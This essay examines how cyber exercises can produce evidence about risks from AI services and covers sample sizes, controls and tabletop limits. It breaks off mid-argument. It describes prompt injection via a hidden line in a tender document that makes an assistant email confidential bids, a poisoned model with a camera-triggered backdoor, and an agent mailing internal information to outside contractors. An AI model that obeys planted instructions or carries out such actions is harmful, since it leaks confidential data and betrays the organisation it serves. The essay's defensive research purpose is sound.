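# Using cyber exercises to gather evidence on risks from AI services

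## Cyber exercises, AI services and the risks to be studied

A cyber exercise is a rehearsal in which people respond to simulated attacks on computer systems. Governments, armed forces and companies hold them to train staff and to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Some organisers now include AI services, as targets or as tools for one side. An AI service is a deployed AI model together with the software, data and permissions around it. These exercises can produce evidence about the risks of AI services as well as give the players practice. The quality of that evidence depends on what the organisers built and recorded.

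### Two exercises from late 2026

Finland's national cyber security exercise, KYHA, is a series of five-day events for different groups of public bodies. The round for security authorities ran from 21 to 25 September 2026 at Jamk University of Applied Sciences. Artificial intelligence was a target in the exercise for the first time, according to a news headline in *Cyber Security*, Jamk's overview of its work in the field. The notice under the headline gives the dates and venue but does not identify the AI system, describe the attack or report what the defenders learned. It therefore supports only the statement that AI was among the targets. The lessons would differ depending on whether the target was a chatbot, a component that sorts security alarms or a set of training data.

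Jamk's claim of a "first" also applies only to KYHA. The National Land Survey of Finland reported that an earlier Finnish exercise it took part in, the sixth in a series called Taisto, had AI among its themes, alongside phishing and hybrid influence activities. However, an exercise can have AI as a theme without making it a target, and Jamk's claim may well be correct for its own series. The claim deserves attention because of who takes part in KYHA. Jamk's *National cyber exercise tests the skills of security authorities* (2023) reports that more than 200 people from nearly 20 organisations took part that year, and gives the police, the Defence Forces, the Border Guard and Customs as examples of the authorities on which Finnish society relies.

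NATO, by contrast, runs Cyber Coalition, its main annual exercise in collective cyber defence, without AI. The 2026 exercise ended on 4 December after a week of play run from Tallinn. "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise," Alan Sewell, one of its lead planners, told The Irish Times (2026). The newspaper adds that the planners are hesitant because of security and ethical issues around "unleashing AI". That explanation is the reporter's wording, not a quotation from Sewell, and does not specify the issues. The word "unleashing" suggests a worry about the attacking side using AI, which would not by itself rule out including a passive AI system as a target. Sewell's own statement is broader and seems to cover both.

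The reported scenarios fit his account. The Irish players had to stop an enemy from stealing data from a classified network, crippling the energy grid and interfering with satellite communications. Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site, describes another main scenario, in which participants investigated a compromised counter-drone system, with malware that the NATO Cyber Security Centre had written for the purpose. (The Irish Times reports some 1,800 participants in the event, and Fakti.bg some 1,300.) So even a very large and realistic exercise may provide no evidence about AI services, because none was in play.

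### How an exercise runs

In a tabletop exercise, the players talk through a scenario together, in a room or on a call, without touching a working system. A facilitator describes a situation and the players say what they would do. The facilitator then moves the story on through injects, which are news or events that the organisers introduce during play, such as a call from a journalist or a message from a supplier that its systems are down. The format is cheap and quick. CISA, the United States' cyber security agency, brought together more than 50 experts for its first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents, which took four hours.

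The organisers of a cyber exercise need to know more than the players, because players who have read the scenario in advance would show only that they can follow a script. ANSSI's *AI & CYBER* (2025), a briefing by the French cyber security agency for the facilitators of a crisis-management exercise at the AI Action Summit, is marked "Do not distribute to the players". It describes a three-phase attack on a fictional airport and other companies, in which attackers take up positions in advance, opportunists follow, and a state-sponsored attacker comes last.

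A live-fire exercise uses working machines rather than discussion. Defenders, called the blue team, protect a network while attackers, the red team, try to break into it with real techniques. The organisers, called the white team, set the rules, introduce the injects and keep the score. In the Irish part of Cyber Coalition, for example, the scoring used a map that showed each national team in green while its virtual power grid was running and in red once hackers had crippled it. One of the two Irish teams went red for 10 or 15 minutes and recovered, and the other stayed green. Ireland had more than 90 people in a Dublin barracks, among them 18 from the electricity company ESB, and lawyers to advise on dealing with allies and adversaries.

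Because the attacks are real, they are run in a cyber range, an isolated network of machines, data and simulated users where they can do no damage. In *Valmistavan teollisuuden kyberuhkiin varautumiseen vahvistusta uudella harjoitusympäristöllä*, Huoltovarmuuskeskus (2026), the Finnish agency responsible for security of supply, describes a range it is developing with Jamk for manufacturers. The range has the usual purpose of letting companies rehearse situations that they cannot test in real production systems.

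Isolating a cyber range from the internet limits how it can include AI services. Jamk's own range, the Realistic Global Cyber Environment, has no connection to the internet, but many AI services send every question over the internet to a model on a provider's computers. Unless the organisers open a controlled link, an AI service inside such a range has to run on a model installed there or on an imitation, and somebody has to play the role of the provider.

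Realism also depends on the scenario. In earlier years the Cyber Coalition teams defended an imaginary ally, while in 2026 they defended digital versions of their own countries. NATO and national planners wrote broad storylines, and each country adapted them to its actual infrastructure. An operator can learn more from an exercise on a copy of its own grid than from one on a fictional grid, provided that the relevant parts of the copy are accurate.

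After an exercise, the organisers write an after-action report on what happened, how the teams responded and what should change. ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, plans to use such reports to identify weaknesses exposed by its 2026 exercise, as Digital Watch reported in *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). For outsiders who want evidence, the report matters more than the exercise itself. A press notice can establish that an exercise took place, but outsiders need a record of the set-up, the attacks and the responses to judge what kinds of claim the exercise can support.

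### An AI service and its layers

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A government ministry gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from internal documents, such as travel rules, procurement guidance, minutes and personnel policies. The assistant can also send email and open support tickets with the IT department. The ministry rents the model from an outside company.

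Suppose an official asks how much she may claim for a hotel in Brussels. The software around the model searches the internal documents for relevant passages, combines them with a set of standing instructions and the question, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools, for instance to send a message with a given recipient, subject and body. If the assistant's permissions allow it, the software carries out the request and sends the result back to the model. It then shows the official the reply and writes an entry in the log.

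"The AI" is thus only one part of the service, and a failure can start in any of the others.

| Layer | What it does | In the ministry's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Takes in questions and shows answers | A chat window on the staff intranet |
| Instructions | Standing text that tells the model how to behave | "Answer only from ministry documents" |
| Model | Produces text from text | A rented language model |
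| Data sources | Material that the service can look up | The internal document store |
| Tools | Let the service act outside the chat | Sending mail, opening tickets |
| Permissions | Fix what the service may read and do | An account that can open more folders than most staff can, and that can send mail without anyone's approval |
| Logs | Record questions, retrieved passages, answers and actions | Entries kept by the ministry, and possibly others kept by the provider |
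| Provider | Runs and updates the model | The outside company |

The tools also make the assistant an agent, the usual word for an AI service that takes actions as well as producing text. The broad permissions are a deliberate flaw in the example, but a plausible one, because a single account with wide access is the easiest option to set up.

Services of this kind are already common in critical sectors. In the spring of 2026 Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, surveyed organisations critical to security of supply and published the results as *Tekoälyn käyttö kriittisillä sektoreilla* (2026). Ninety per cent of respondents used AI, but only 41 per cent had carried out threat modelling on their systems (working out who might attack them and how), and only 28 per cent thought they knew enough about AI security. Although Traficom calls the figures indicative, the gap between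 use and threat analysis is wide, and an exercise might help to fill it.

### Five risks

The KYHA headline brings to mind the risk of an attack on the service. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the service reads so that the service follows the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives its standing instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's question as one run of text, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from quoted material. For example, a supplier might send the ministry a tender document that includes an instruction, in tiny print, for any AI reading it to email the competing bids to an outside address. When an official asks the assistant for a summary of the tender, it could follow that instruction and send the bids.

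Attackers can also poison the training data, which means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. In the ANSSI briefing's scenario, they do this and later trigger a hidden backdoor. A milder version doesn't require a break-in. In the University of Jyväskylä article *Tekoäly teki verkkohuijauksista uskottavampia* (2026), the lecturer Panu Moilanen says that some actors already feed AI models false information to change their answers.

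Information can leak through ordinary use, without an attacker. For example, a clerk might ask the assistant whether her unit will move to another building, and the assistant, whose account can open the personnel department's folder, might summarise a confidential memo on redundancies without anyone having broken a rule. Information can also leak outside the organisation, when an official pastes a classified paragraph into the chat window and the software sends it to the provider. A red team would never find these leaks by attacking. Organisers can detect them only if simulated staff do ordinary work with the service and the organisers know which records each person is entitled to see.

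Another risk is that staff rely on wrong output. For example, the assistant might quote a procurement threshold that the ministry changed last year, and an official might then sign a contract without the tender that the law now requires. The error causes harm when a person acts on it, so measuring the risk requires counting how often staff check the output as well as how often the model is wrong.

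An agent can cause harm without that human step. For example, an official might write "let the group know about the delay", and the assistant might email the internal explanation to a distribution list that includes outside contractors. The assistant chose the wrong action and its permissions allowed it, even though no attacker was involved and the message may be accurate. In the Al Bayan article *الإمارات تعزز أمنها السيبراني بمناورات تحاكي هجمات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an information-security manager at the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications and digital government authority warned that an assistant that manages mail and meetings could expose sensitive information if it acted on instructions in incoming messages without verifying them. He wanted organisations to decide what such a system can access and which actions need human approval before they switch it on.

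The last risk is an outage or a change at the provider. The company's computers could fail during a crisis, leaving the ministry without the assistant, or the company could replace the model with a newer version that handles the same instructions differently. The ministry may not notice the replacement, since it has changed nothing itself. For outages, the natural question is what staff would do without the service. The Emirati official said that his authority had prepared this year to fall back on paper records and physical backups if digital systems failed. A ministry might find this harder than it expects if its staff have stopped learning where documents are kept.

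Real incidents combine these risks. The poisoned tender involves an attack, a leak and an action through a tool in a single email. It makes sense to classify an incident by what triggered it, because the remedy depends on the trigger. If somebody intended the harm, the incident is an attack, whatever form the damage took. If a failure or an update at the provider started it, it is a provider incident. Among the remaining cases, a harmful step through a tool counts as agent action, a disclosure in an answer or a prompt as leakage, and a false answer that someone trusted as wrong output. Borderline cases will remain, but organisers who set a rule like this before the exercise begins can avoid counting one incident three times.

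### Attackers who use AI

All five risks come from an organisation's own AI service. An exercise may also include a separate risk from attackers who use AI against any kind of system. The Emirati authority's exercise simulated an AI-assisted attack on government networks, although its official's warning concerned an assistant used by defenders. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Crossed Swords 2026, run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, uses AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak programme to train offensive teams. NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise does not include attackers' use of AI.

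Such training is mainly a response to concern about speed. Traficom (2026) listed the use of AI in attacks among its key concerns for the first half of the year. At the end of Cyber Coalition, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, said that the time attackers take to exploit a flaw after discovering it could once be years but might shrink to hours or even minutes. An exercise with an AI-assisted red team can test whether defenders keep up. But if the network under attack contains no AI service, the exercise provides no evidence about leakage, wrong output or the other risks above.

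When the red team uses AI to attack an AI service, the risks from each are easy to confuse. For example, the red team might use a language model to write a thousand versions of the hidden line in the tender document, and one might get past the ministry's assistant. The success could be due to a weak assistant, the attacker's ability to try so many versions, or both. To find out, the organisers would have to log which versions failed and repeat the attack with a few lines written by a person.

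## What an exercise result can be evidence of

Suppose that in one exercise a hidden line in a tender document gets past the ministry's assistant, which mails the competing bids to the red team, and that in another exercise nothing of the kind happens. People who read the two after-action reports may want to draw any of five conclusions:

1. A possibility: the assistant can send confidential bids to an outsider.
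2. A route: it sends them because it follows an instruction hidden in a document.
3. A comparison: it leaks less often if an official must approve each email than if nobody has to.
4. A rate: it leaks in a certain share of cases, say for one team in four.
5. An absence: it does not leak bids.

These claims need very different amounts of evidence, and three kinds of validity help to sort them. Construct validity is whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Here, that means whether the events the organisers counted as leaks were leaks. Internal validity is whether the stated cause produced the effect within the exercise. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, systems, places and times.

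### What each claim needs

One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible, and most of the difficulty lies in construct validity. A language model can invent plausible bids, so an email containing company names and prices does not prove that the assistant opened the bid folder. Organisers can test this by placing a planted secret in the folder, which is a unique false record such as a bid of €4,817,263 from a company that does not exist. If that figure appears in the red team's mailbox and nobody gave it to them, it came from the folder. The real ministry's assistant may still have narrower permissions than the copy in the exercise, in which case the leak is possible only in the copy.

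The organisers need more than a log to establish a route. The log might show that the assistant read the tender and then sent the email, but the official might also have asked it to circulate the bids, using an address list that happened to include an outsider. To test whether the hidden line caused the leak, the organisers can restore the system to its earlier state and repeat the request with and without the line. Each version needs several runs because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If the assistant mails the bids in nine runs out of ten with the line and in none out of ten without it, the line is almost certainly the cause in that set-up. Other routes to the same leak may exist.

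A comparison depends above all on internal validity, because the groups should differ only in the design under study. If each team decides whether to require approval for email, the careful teams will probably choose it, and they might have leaked less without it. The same problem arises whenever researchers compare techniques that teams chose for themselves, because a technique that the best teams favour can look effective even if it does not help. For example, Tammsoo (2026) used interviews and official performance figures to evaluate blue-team techniques in a thesis on the 2024 edition of Locked Shields, the annual live-fire exercise of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

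A rate needs a denominator as well as a count. Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk*, break risk down as follows:

Risk = impact × probability of an attack × probability of compromise, given an attack

An exercise can inform only the last term, because the organisers ordered the attack themselves. "One team in four" therefore means one in four of the teams that received a poisoned tender from this particular red team. When there is no attacker, the leak rate depends on the mix of simulated office work. Simulated staff who ask mostly about personnel matters will trigger more leaks than staff who ask about hotel rates. Whether a rate carries over to a real organisation is a separate question of external validity.

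The hardest claim to support is that a problem is absent. If a week passes without a recorded leak, the red team may have attacked the mail server and never tried the assistant, the logs may have missed a leak, or the blue team may have switched the assistant off on the first morning. Di Tizio and colleagues note that a system with no functionality can be perfectly secure, and they propose bots that act as ordinary customers to check that the service still works. In the ministry's case, simulated officials could keep asking about travel rules and record whether they get a usable answer. Even if the organisers rule out all three explanations, they have observed only a series of trials without a leak, and the strength of their conclusion depends on the number of trials.

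### Training against experiment

Most organisers hold exercises to train people, and an exercise that trains people well is often a poor experiment. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (Seker, 2019) distinguishes exercises by how much the organisers write in advance. In a tabletop exercise, they prepare everything. In a hybrid exercise, they prepare the injects, and the red team attacks live. In what Seker calls a full live exercise, the white team also devises injects during play to suit the blue teams' progress, and the red team develops new attacks in response to the blue teams' defences. Adapting the exercise during play makes sense for teaching, because a team that stops the first attack within an hour would otherwise learn little for the rest of the day.

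Adjusting an exercise while it runs can badly distort a comparison. Suppose eight teams have an assistant that needs approval to send email and eight have one that does not. By Tuesday, several teams whose assistant needs no approval have lost their bids and are struggling, so the white team gives them a hint. The red team, which has failed against the other eight, writes a subtler line to fool the officials who approve the emails. By Friday, both groups have had about the same number of leaks. The organisers cannot tell whether approval is useless or whether the adjustments hid its benefit.

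Seker also says that the red team should attack all blue teams equally. A researcher would want this too, but it is hard to combine with attacks that respond to each team's defences. Scores may also be poor measurements, even when they are good enough to motivate players. Seker says they usually rest on the white team's judgement and that the blue teams are very likely to object. Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, describes a problem of construct validity at Locked Shields. Teams in early editions could earn extra points for cooperating, but it proved difficult to measure cooperation in a meaningful way or to reconcile it with the competition.

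The conflict also appears when researchers use equipment built for training. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting a commercial training range to study the biases of expert attackers. Unlike a trainee, a research participant who fails cannot try again, because he has already seen the scenario. The researchers also needed a record of how the attackers behaved along the way, whereas trainers mainly need to know whether someone reached the objective.

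Software on each attacker's machine helped weak participants without spoiling the comparison. It delivered hints on a timer, in the form of messages from teammates, so no instructor could favour one condition over the other. Results gathered with this kind of help can still be used to compare two designs, but the success rate of attackers with hints is weak evidence of how often they would succeed unaided.

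Organisers of a large exercise could apply the same idea by reserving the first day or two for a fixed script, with the same attacks and timed hints for everyone, and leaving the rest of the week to the instructors. The fixed part would bore some players and overwhelm others, so the training would suffer a little.

### Exercises as a platform for experiments

Experiments in cyber exercises are useful partly because records of real attacks are incomplete. Defenders don't know about the attacks they missed. Di Tizio and colleagues quote R. Clayton's remark that such data may reflect "dim attackers getting caught instead of smart attackers getting through". In an exercise, the organisers choose the network, its flaws and its protections, and they can record what both attackers and defenders do. Researchers could use the results to check a security metric, by seeing whether networks with worse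 scores are compromised sooner, or to estimate how much a protective measure helps. This works only if the organisers control the variables that bear on the question and what they measure is relevant to security outside the exercise.

Di Tizio and colleagues turn this general case into a plan based on capture-the-flag contests, in which participants score by breaking into systems or defending them. Participants first answer questions about their skills and learn to use the range before the trials begin. They then attack, starting each trial from a clean copy of the system. Outside experts judge whether an attack succeeded when software cannot. The preferred measure is the share of teams that succeed within the time allowed. The researchers considered finer scores for partial success but thought them less reliable for a first experiment, because experts would have to decide how much each partial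 success was worth, which would bring back the subjectivity the researchers wanted to avoid.

They would run the attacks against an automatically managed system and against one with human defenders. The difference in successful attacks would measure what the defenders contributed. The plan could work for the ministry's assistant, first with a scripted official who approves every email and then with real players. It remains a proposal, and they leave open whether another group with similar skills would produce the same result. They say that red-team assessments do not replicate well because the results depend on the team and its tools.

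*Evaluation of a Red Team Automation Tool in Live Cyber Defence Exercises* (Holm and Reuben, 2024) reports an experiment in which 72 network security analysts in two live-fire exercises faced attacks from human red teams and from Lore, a tool that automates a red team's work. Holm and Reuben compared the analysts' incident reports with what had really happened and tested ten hypotheses about differences between the two sources. None of the tests found a statistically significant difference, and they concluded that the analysts could not tell the sources apart and performed similarly against both. The experiment shows that this kind of research is feasible, but the non-significant results alone do not establish that conclusion, because a test can miss a real difference when the sample is small or the data are noisy. To support a claim of similarity, researchers need an estimate precise enough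 to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

### The Tularosa study

Tularosa was a larger and more tightly controlled experiment, although it took place on a purpose-built range and not in an exercise. It tested whether defenders can hinder attackers with decoys, which are fake machines placed among the real ones, and whether it matters if the attackers have heard that deception may be in use. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Companies in several American states supplied professional red-teamers under contract. Each worked alone on a copy of the same network, which had 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which responded to scans much as real machines would but could not be broken into. Only some participants read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

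*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results. The analysis covers 123 of the 139 participants and excludes the rest, mostly because of data problems in one session and a late start in another.

| Group | People analysed | Mean successful break-ins reported | Mean alerts for EternalBlue attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
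| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

People with decoys on their network reported fewer successes (p = 0.011) and set off fewer alerts for EternalBlue (p = 0.014), a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. The designers had deliberately left several machines open to this attack, and the alerts come from detection software that the researchers ran on the recorded traffic. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if decoys had no effect. Thirteen people without decoys copied valuable files from the network, compared with six with decoys, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.055).

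The experiment's internal validity is good by the standards of the field, because everyone had the same tools and time, and staff read the instructions from a script. But the researchers assigned people to conditions only "pseudo-randomly", and where possible put everyone in a session into the same condition. The effect of anything peculiar to a session, such as a tired group from a single employer, could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the decoys.

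The researchers also checked whether participants believed they were being deceived. On a scale from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception), belief averaged 3.60 among people with decoys and 2.19 among those without. The warning made less difference, with averages of 3.21 and 2.58, and that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Claims about the effect of the warning are therefore weaker than claims about the effect of the decoys.

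The measures of success are more of a problem. The designers did not give the attackers a single target to steal, because they thought this would be unrealistic and might change the attackers' behaviour. The 2021 analysis therefore uses many measures, including keystrokes, alerts, stolen files and minutes before the first contact with a decoy. If researchers ran 20 independent tests of a defence that did nothing, they would have a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 (1 − 0.95^20). The Tularosa measures are not independent, and those reported for the decoys mostly point the same way, which is reassuring. But the analysis omits some non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so a reader cannot tell how many came out differently.

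The results could also be interpreted in more than one way. People with the warning touched a decoy after about 12 minutes on average, and people without it after about 21. The researchers had treated delay as a sign that deception works, so the faster contact might seem to count against the warning. They considered this but preferred the explanation that the warning had wasted attackers' time by making them hunt for the deception, as one participant reported. Some of the printed figures are also inconsistent, since the average number of reported successes for everyone with decoys is 1.4, which does not fit with group averages of 2.3 and 1.9.

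The study supports the comparative claim that decoys hindered these professionals on this network. It is weaker evidence about other settings, because the participants worked alone for a day per network, while most were used to working in groups of two or three for a week or two. In another controlled experiment, *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on individual machines prevented people from completing a specific theft of data. Success is easier to measure on a defined task like this. In *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data*, the Tularosa team argue that capture-the-flag events are rarely designed to measure human performance or psychology, and that researchers need controlled experiments to measure these.

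### What sixteen teams can show

Most exercises have fewer teams than the Tularosa study had participants. Sixteen teams would be a good number for a large live-fire exercise. Suppose 16 teams each defend a copy of the ministry's network, and the red team sends each of them the same poisoned tender.

If all 16 teams finish without a leak, the organisers can say with 95% confidence only that the true leak rate is below about 17%, so the service could still leak for one team in six. If the leak rate is r and the teams do not influence one another, the probability of 16 clean results is (1 − r)^16, which falls to 5% when r is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. Lowering the limit to 5% would require 59 teams without a leak, and lowering it to 1% would require 299.

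If four of the 16 assistants leak, the best estimate of the leak rate is 25%, with an exact 95% interval from about 7% to 52%. If the true rate were 7%, four or more assistants would leak only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 52%, four or fewer would leak about as rarely. The organisers have shown that the leak is neither very rare nor nearly universal under these conditions, but they would mislead readers by reporting "a 25% risk" without the interval.

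Comparisons have the same problem. Suppose six of the eight teams without email approval suffer a leak, against two of the eight teams with approval. Leaks are two-thirds lower with approval, but there are too few teams to tell whether approval made the difference. If approval had no effect and eight of the 16 teams were going to leak in any case, there would be 12,870 ways to choose which eight. In 849 of them, at least six of the leaks fall in the group without approval, and in another 849 at least six fall in the other group. The two-sided p-value is therefore 1,698 / 12,870, or about 0.13, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in eight. With seven leaks against one, the p-value would be 0.01, so a different outcome for one team in each group could change the conclusion.

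It is tempting to escape the problem by counting players instead of teams. If each team has 20 members, the exercise has 320 people, and the organisers might measure how many of them check the assistant's answers before acting. But members of a team share a leader, habits and information, so their behaviour is correlated. If the correlation within teams is 0.2, the standard adjustment is:

320 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2) = 320 / 4.8 ≈ 67

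The 320 players provide about as much information as 67 independent people. If a quarter of them fail to check, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, rather than the 5 we would get by treating the players as independent. Larger teams would add little, because with a within-team correlation of 0.2, 16 teams of any size provide no more information than 80 independent people (16 / 0.2). Organisers who want better evidence should therefore recruit more teams.

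The adjustment also applies to Tularosa, where the 123 people came from 15 sessions. They worked alone, so the correlation within sessions was probably low, but even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the effective number to about 90. The teams in an exercise may not be independent either, because a red team that learns from its first few attempts will attack the last team with more skill than the first.

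### Better designs

Random assignment is the most important remedy for an unfair comparison. The organisers draw lots to decide which teams get the assistant with email approval before seeing any team perform. With only 16 teams, a bad draw could still put most of the strong ones on the same side. To prevent this, the organisers can pair teams of similar experience and toss a coin within each pair. Everyone on a team should get the same version of the assistant, since colleagues who share an office would soon notice if their assistants behaved differently. Random assignment costs almost nothing and would also work in a tabletop exercise.

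A crossover design gets more evidence from the same number of teams. Each team plays one session with approval and one without, and half the teams play the session with approval first, so the organisers can compare every team with itself. Suppose that 12 of the 16 teams leak without approval and four leak with it, the same proportions as before. Suppose also that three teams leak both times and three never do. Of the remaining ten, nine leak only without approval and one leaks only with it. If approval made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to leak in either session. A split at least as uneven as nine to one would then occur in 22 cases out of 1,024, or about 2% of the time, so this result would be fairly strong evidence that approval makes a difference.

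In a crossover, what players learn in the first exercise can change how they play the second. A team that lost its bids to a hidden line on Monday will look for hidden lines on Wednesday. To address this, Guarino and colleagues wrote two parallel scenarios for each of their studies, with different content but the same essential tasks, and built each scenario with and without the manipulation being tested. Each study had 34 participants, who attacked twice, once in each condition. The order made no detectable difference in three of the four completed studies, and affected one of five performance measures in the other. For the ministry, the second scenario might hide its instruction in a job application instead of a tender. Preparing the scenarios takes considerable work, although Guarino and colleagues report that two developers could complete most of the work on a scenario in two to four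 weeks.

Organisers can also pool several editions of an exercise. Four editions with 16 teams each and no leaks would lower the upper limit on the leak rate from 17% to under 5%. Pooling is legitimate only if the editions use the same attack, tasks, definition of a leak and assistant. Keeping the same assistant is difficult if the provider replaces the model every few months. Teams that return each year don't provide independent evidence, because they remember the last edition. Pooling is safer for comparisons, since organisers can compare the two designs within each edition and then combine the differences.

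Finally, before play begins, the organisers should write down the main outcome, the definition of a leak, the grounds for excluding a team, the help the white team may give and how to count a team that switches its assistant off. If they give a dated copy to someone outside the exercise, readers can see which results address the original question and which the organisers came across afterwards.

Such a plan is useful only if the logs contain the data it needs. Two of Guarino and colleagues' measures failed because the attackers' search commands did not appear in the logs, and a change to daylight saving time made the times in some of their records wrong by an hour. Seker describes a test run held about a week before an exercise with every team except the blue teams. The organisers could use this test run to send one poisoned tender through the ministry's assistant and check that the leak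 appears in the log at the right time and under the right team.

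## What tabletop exercises can show about AI incidents

A tabletop exercise produces no attack logs, so the players' answers are the data. If the ministry held one about the leaked bids, the answers could reveal a lot about the ministry but very little about its AI assistant.

### The CISA exercises and their playbook

In 2024 CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry. The June exercise, at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, brought OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and other companies together with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense. The players worked through how their organisations would respond to a security incident involving an AI-enabled system, and what they would tell one another. The September exercise, in San Francisco, used a scenario from financial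 services. The players, who included critical infrastructure operators bringing AI into their own systems, tried out a draft guide to handling such incidents.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the objectives of the two exercises, which were to explore what the parties could share, examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, find weak points in response plans, and assess what government, industry and foreign partners need from each other. These objectives suited the tabletop format because they concern people and organisations, not how an AI system behaves under attack.

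It is harder to say what the exercises found. CISA issued its press release the day after the Reston event, with praise from ten of the participating companies. The head of one of them, Cranium, was still looking forward to "the insights we will gain". The page on the series offers the first exercise's scenario for others to use but does not list the lessons.

The lessons were meant to go into the guide, which CISA published in January 2025 as the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. CISA describes it as guidance for AI providers, developers and adopters on voluntarily sharing information about incidents. The topic matches the objectives of the exercises, but CISA had already planned a playbook on coordination before the Reston exercise and might have written much the same text without it. The San Francisco exercise offers a better test of whether the exercises influenced the playbook,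 because its players had a draft. Comparing that draft with the January text would show what changed after the exercise, although some changes might have come from reviewers who did not take part.

The playbook's definition of an AI incident remained in use after the exercises. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from May 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) adopted it as their working definition of an attack on an AI system. They also proposed a separate category for harm from misuse or malfunction, which the playbook's definition largely leaves out.

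The playbook depends on companies sharing information, which they do more readily under a 2015 law that protects them from liability. That protection has become less secure. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend the law through 2035.

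CISA has also shrunk. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported in February 2026 that the agency had lost about a third of its staff and had in effect closed a division that coordinated with businesses and other governments. Some organisations that used to ask CISA for help now turn to industry alliances or consultants. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the agency has begun to hire again. It had added more than 200 people by late November and expected to add over 400 more, against a shortfall of nearly 1,000 since January 2025. A player who in 2024 correctly named the person to call at CISA might well reach nobody today. Findings about contacts go out of date quickly, and organisers can keep them current only by repeating the exercise.

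### The US Army's exercises

The US Army has used AI tabletops to look for tools to buy and policies to change. In September 2025, its meeting with about 15 chief executives launched Project ARIA, a programme to bring AI to front-line units, budgeting and supply chains. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, a repost of an article by the Army's press office, describes a half-day follow-up at the Pentagon in April 2026. Fourteen senior security executives, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, discussed a future Indo-Pacific crisis in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapt faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools would help and which policies hindered their use.

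The people best placed to answer the question about tools also sell them. An executive can say in a discussion that her company's agent would stop the attack within seconds, and nobody in the room can check. The Army seems to recognise this, since it intends to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days, which would provide evidence about such claims.

The question about policy suits a tabletop better, because players can look up whether a rule forbids an agent to act on a classified network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the Army's cyber command, said he took away 19 items for reflection and improvement, none of them a specific product. The article does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how many were policy gaps.

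Papers on tabletop exercises often give little detail about how the exercises were evaluated. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) searched the computing and engineering literature and found 14 papers suitable for detailed review. Six of them dealt with evaluating the exercise itself, but none of the six reported a specific research method, and two relied on a discussion with the trainees afterwards. The review covers exercises with an educational goal and excludes papers that used a tabletop only to evaluate something else, so it probably understates how much research uses tabletops in that way. It still gives a fair picture of training exercises, which would be the source of most claims about AI incidents.

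### Who decides what the AI does

The main objection to using tabletop exercises as evidence about AI is that whoever writes the scenario decides what the AI does. The French exercise of February 2025 is an example. In ANSSI's briefing, a fictional supplier offers an open-source model that summarises mail and searches documents. Researchers publish a vulnerability in the model, and opportunistic attackers then use prompt injection to extract confidential information from several companies, including a financial firm called Novatrade Capital. The supplier also sells specialised models for video surveillance, and the one used by a fictional airport contains a hidden backdoor. When a particular symbol appears in view of the cameras, the backdoor causes a false alarm that eventually leads to the evacuation of the airport.

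Each step in this chain is technically plausible. But the players could not have found out whether a real assistant would have given up the information, or whether the backdoor would have survived the supplier's adaptation of the model for the airport. The script settled both questions before they arrived. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. The players never use the AI service, and learn what it does only from injects.
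2. The organisers write the injects.
3. The injects therefore reflect what the organisers believe about the AI service, and would be the same if those beliefs were false.
4. An observation that would be the same whether a claim is true or false is no evidence for the claim.

It follows that the course of play is no evidence about how the AI service behaves. Premise 4 is a consequence of Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of an observation on the odds that a claim is true:

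odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true / probability of the observation if it is false)

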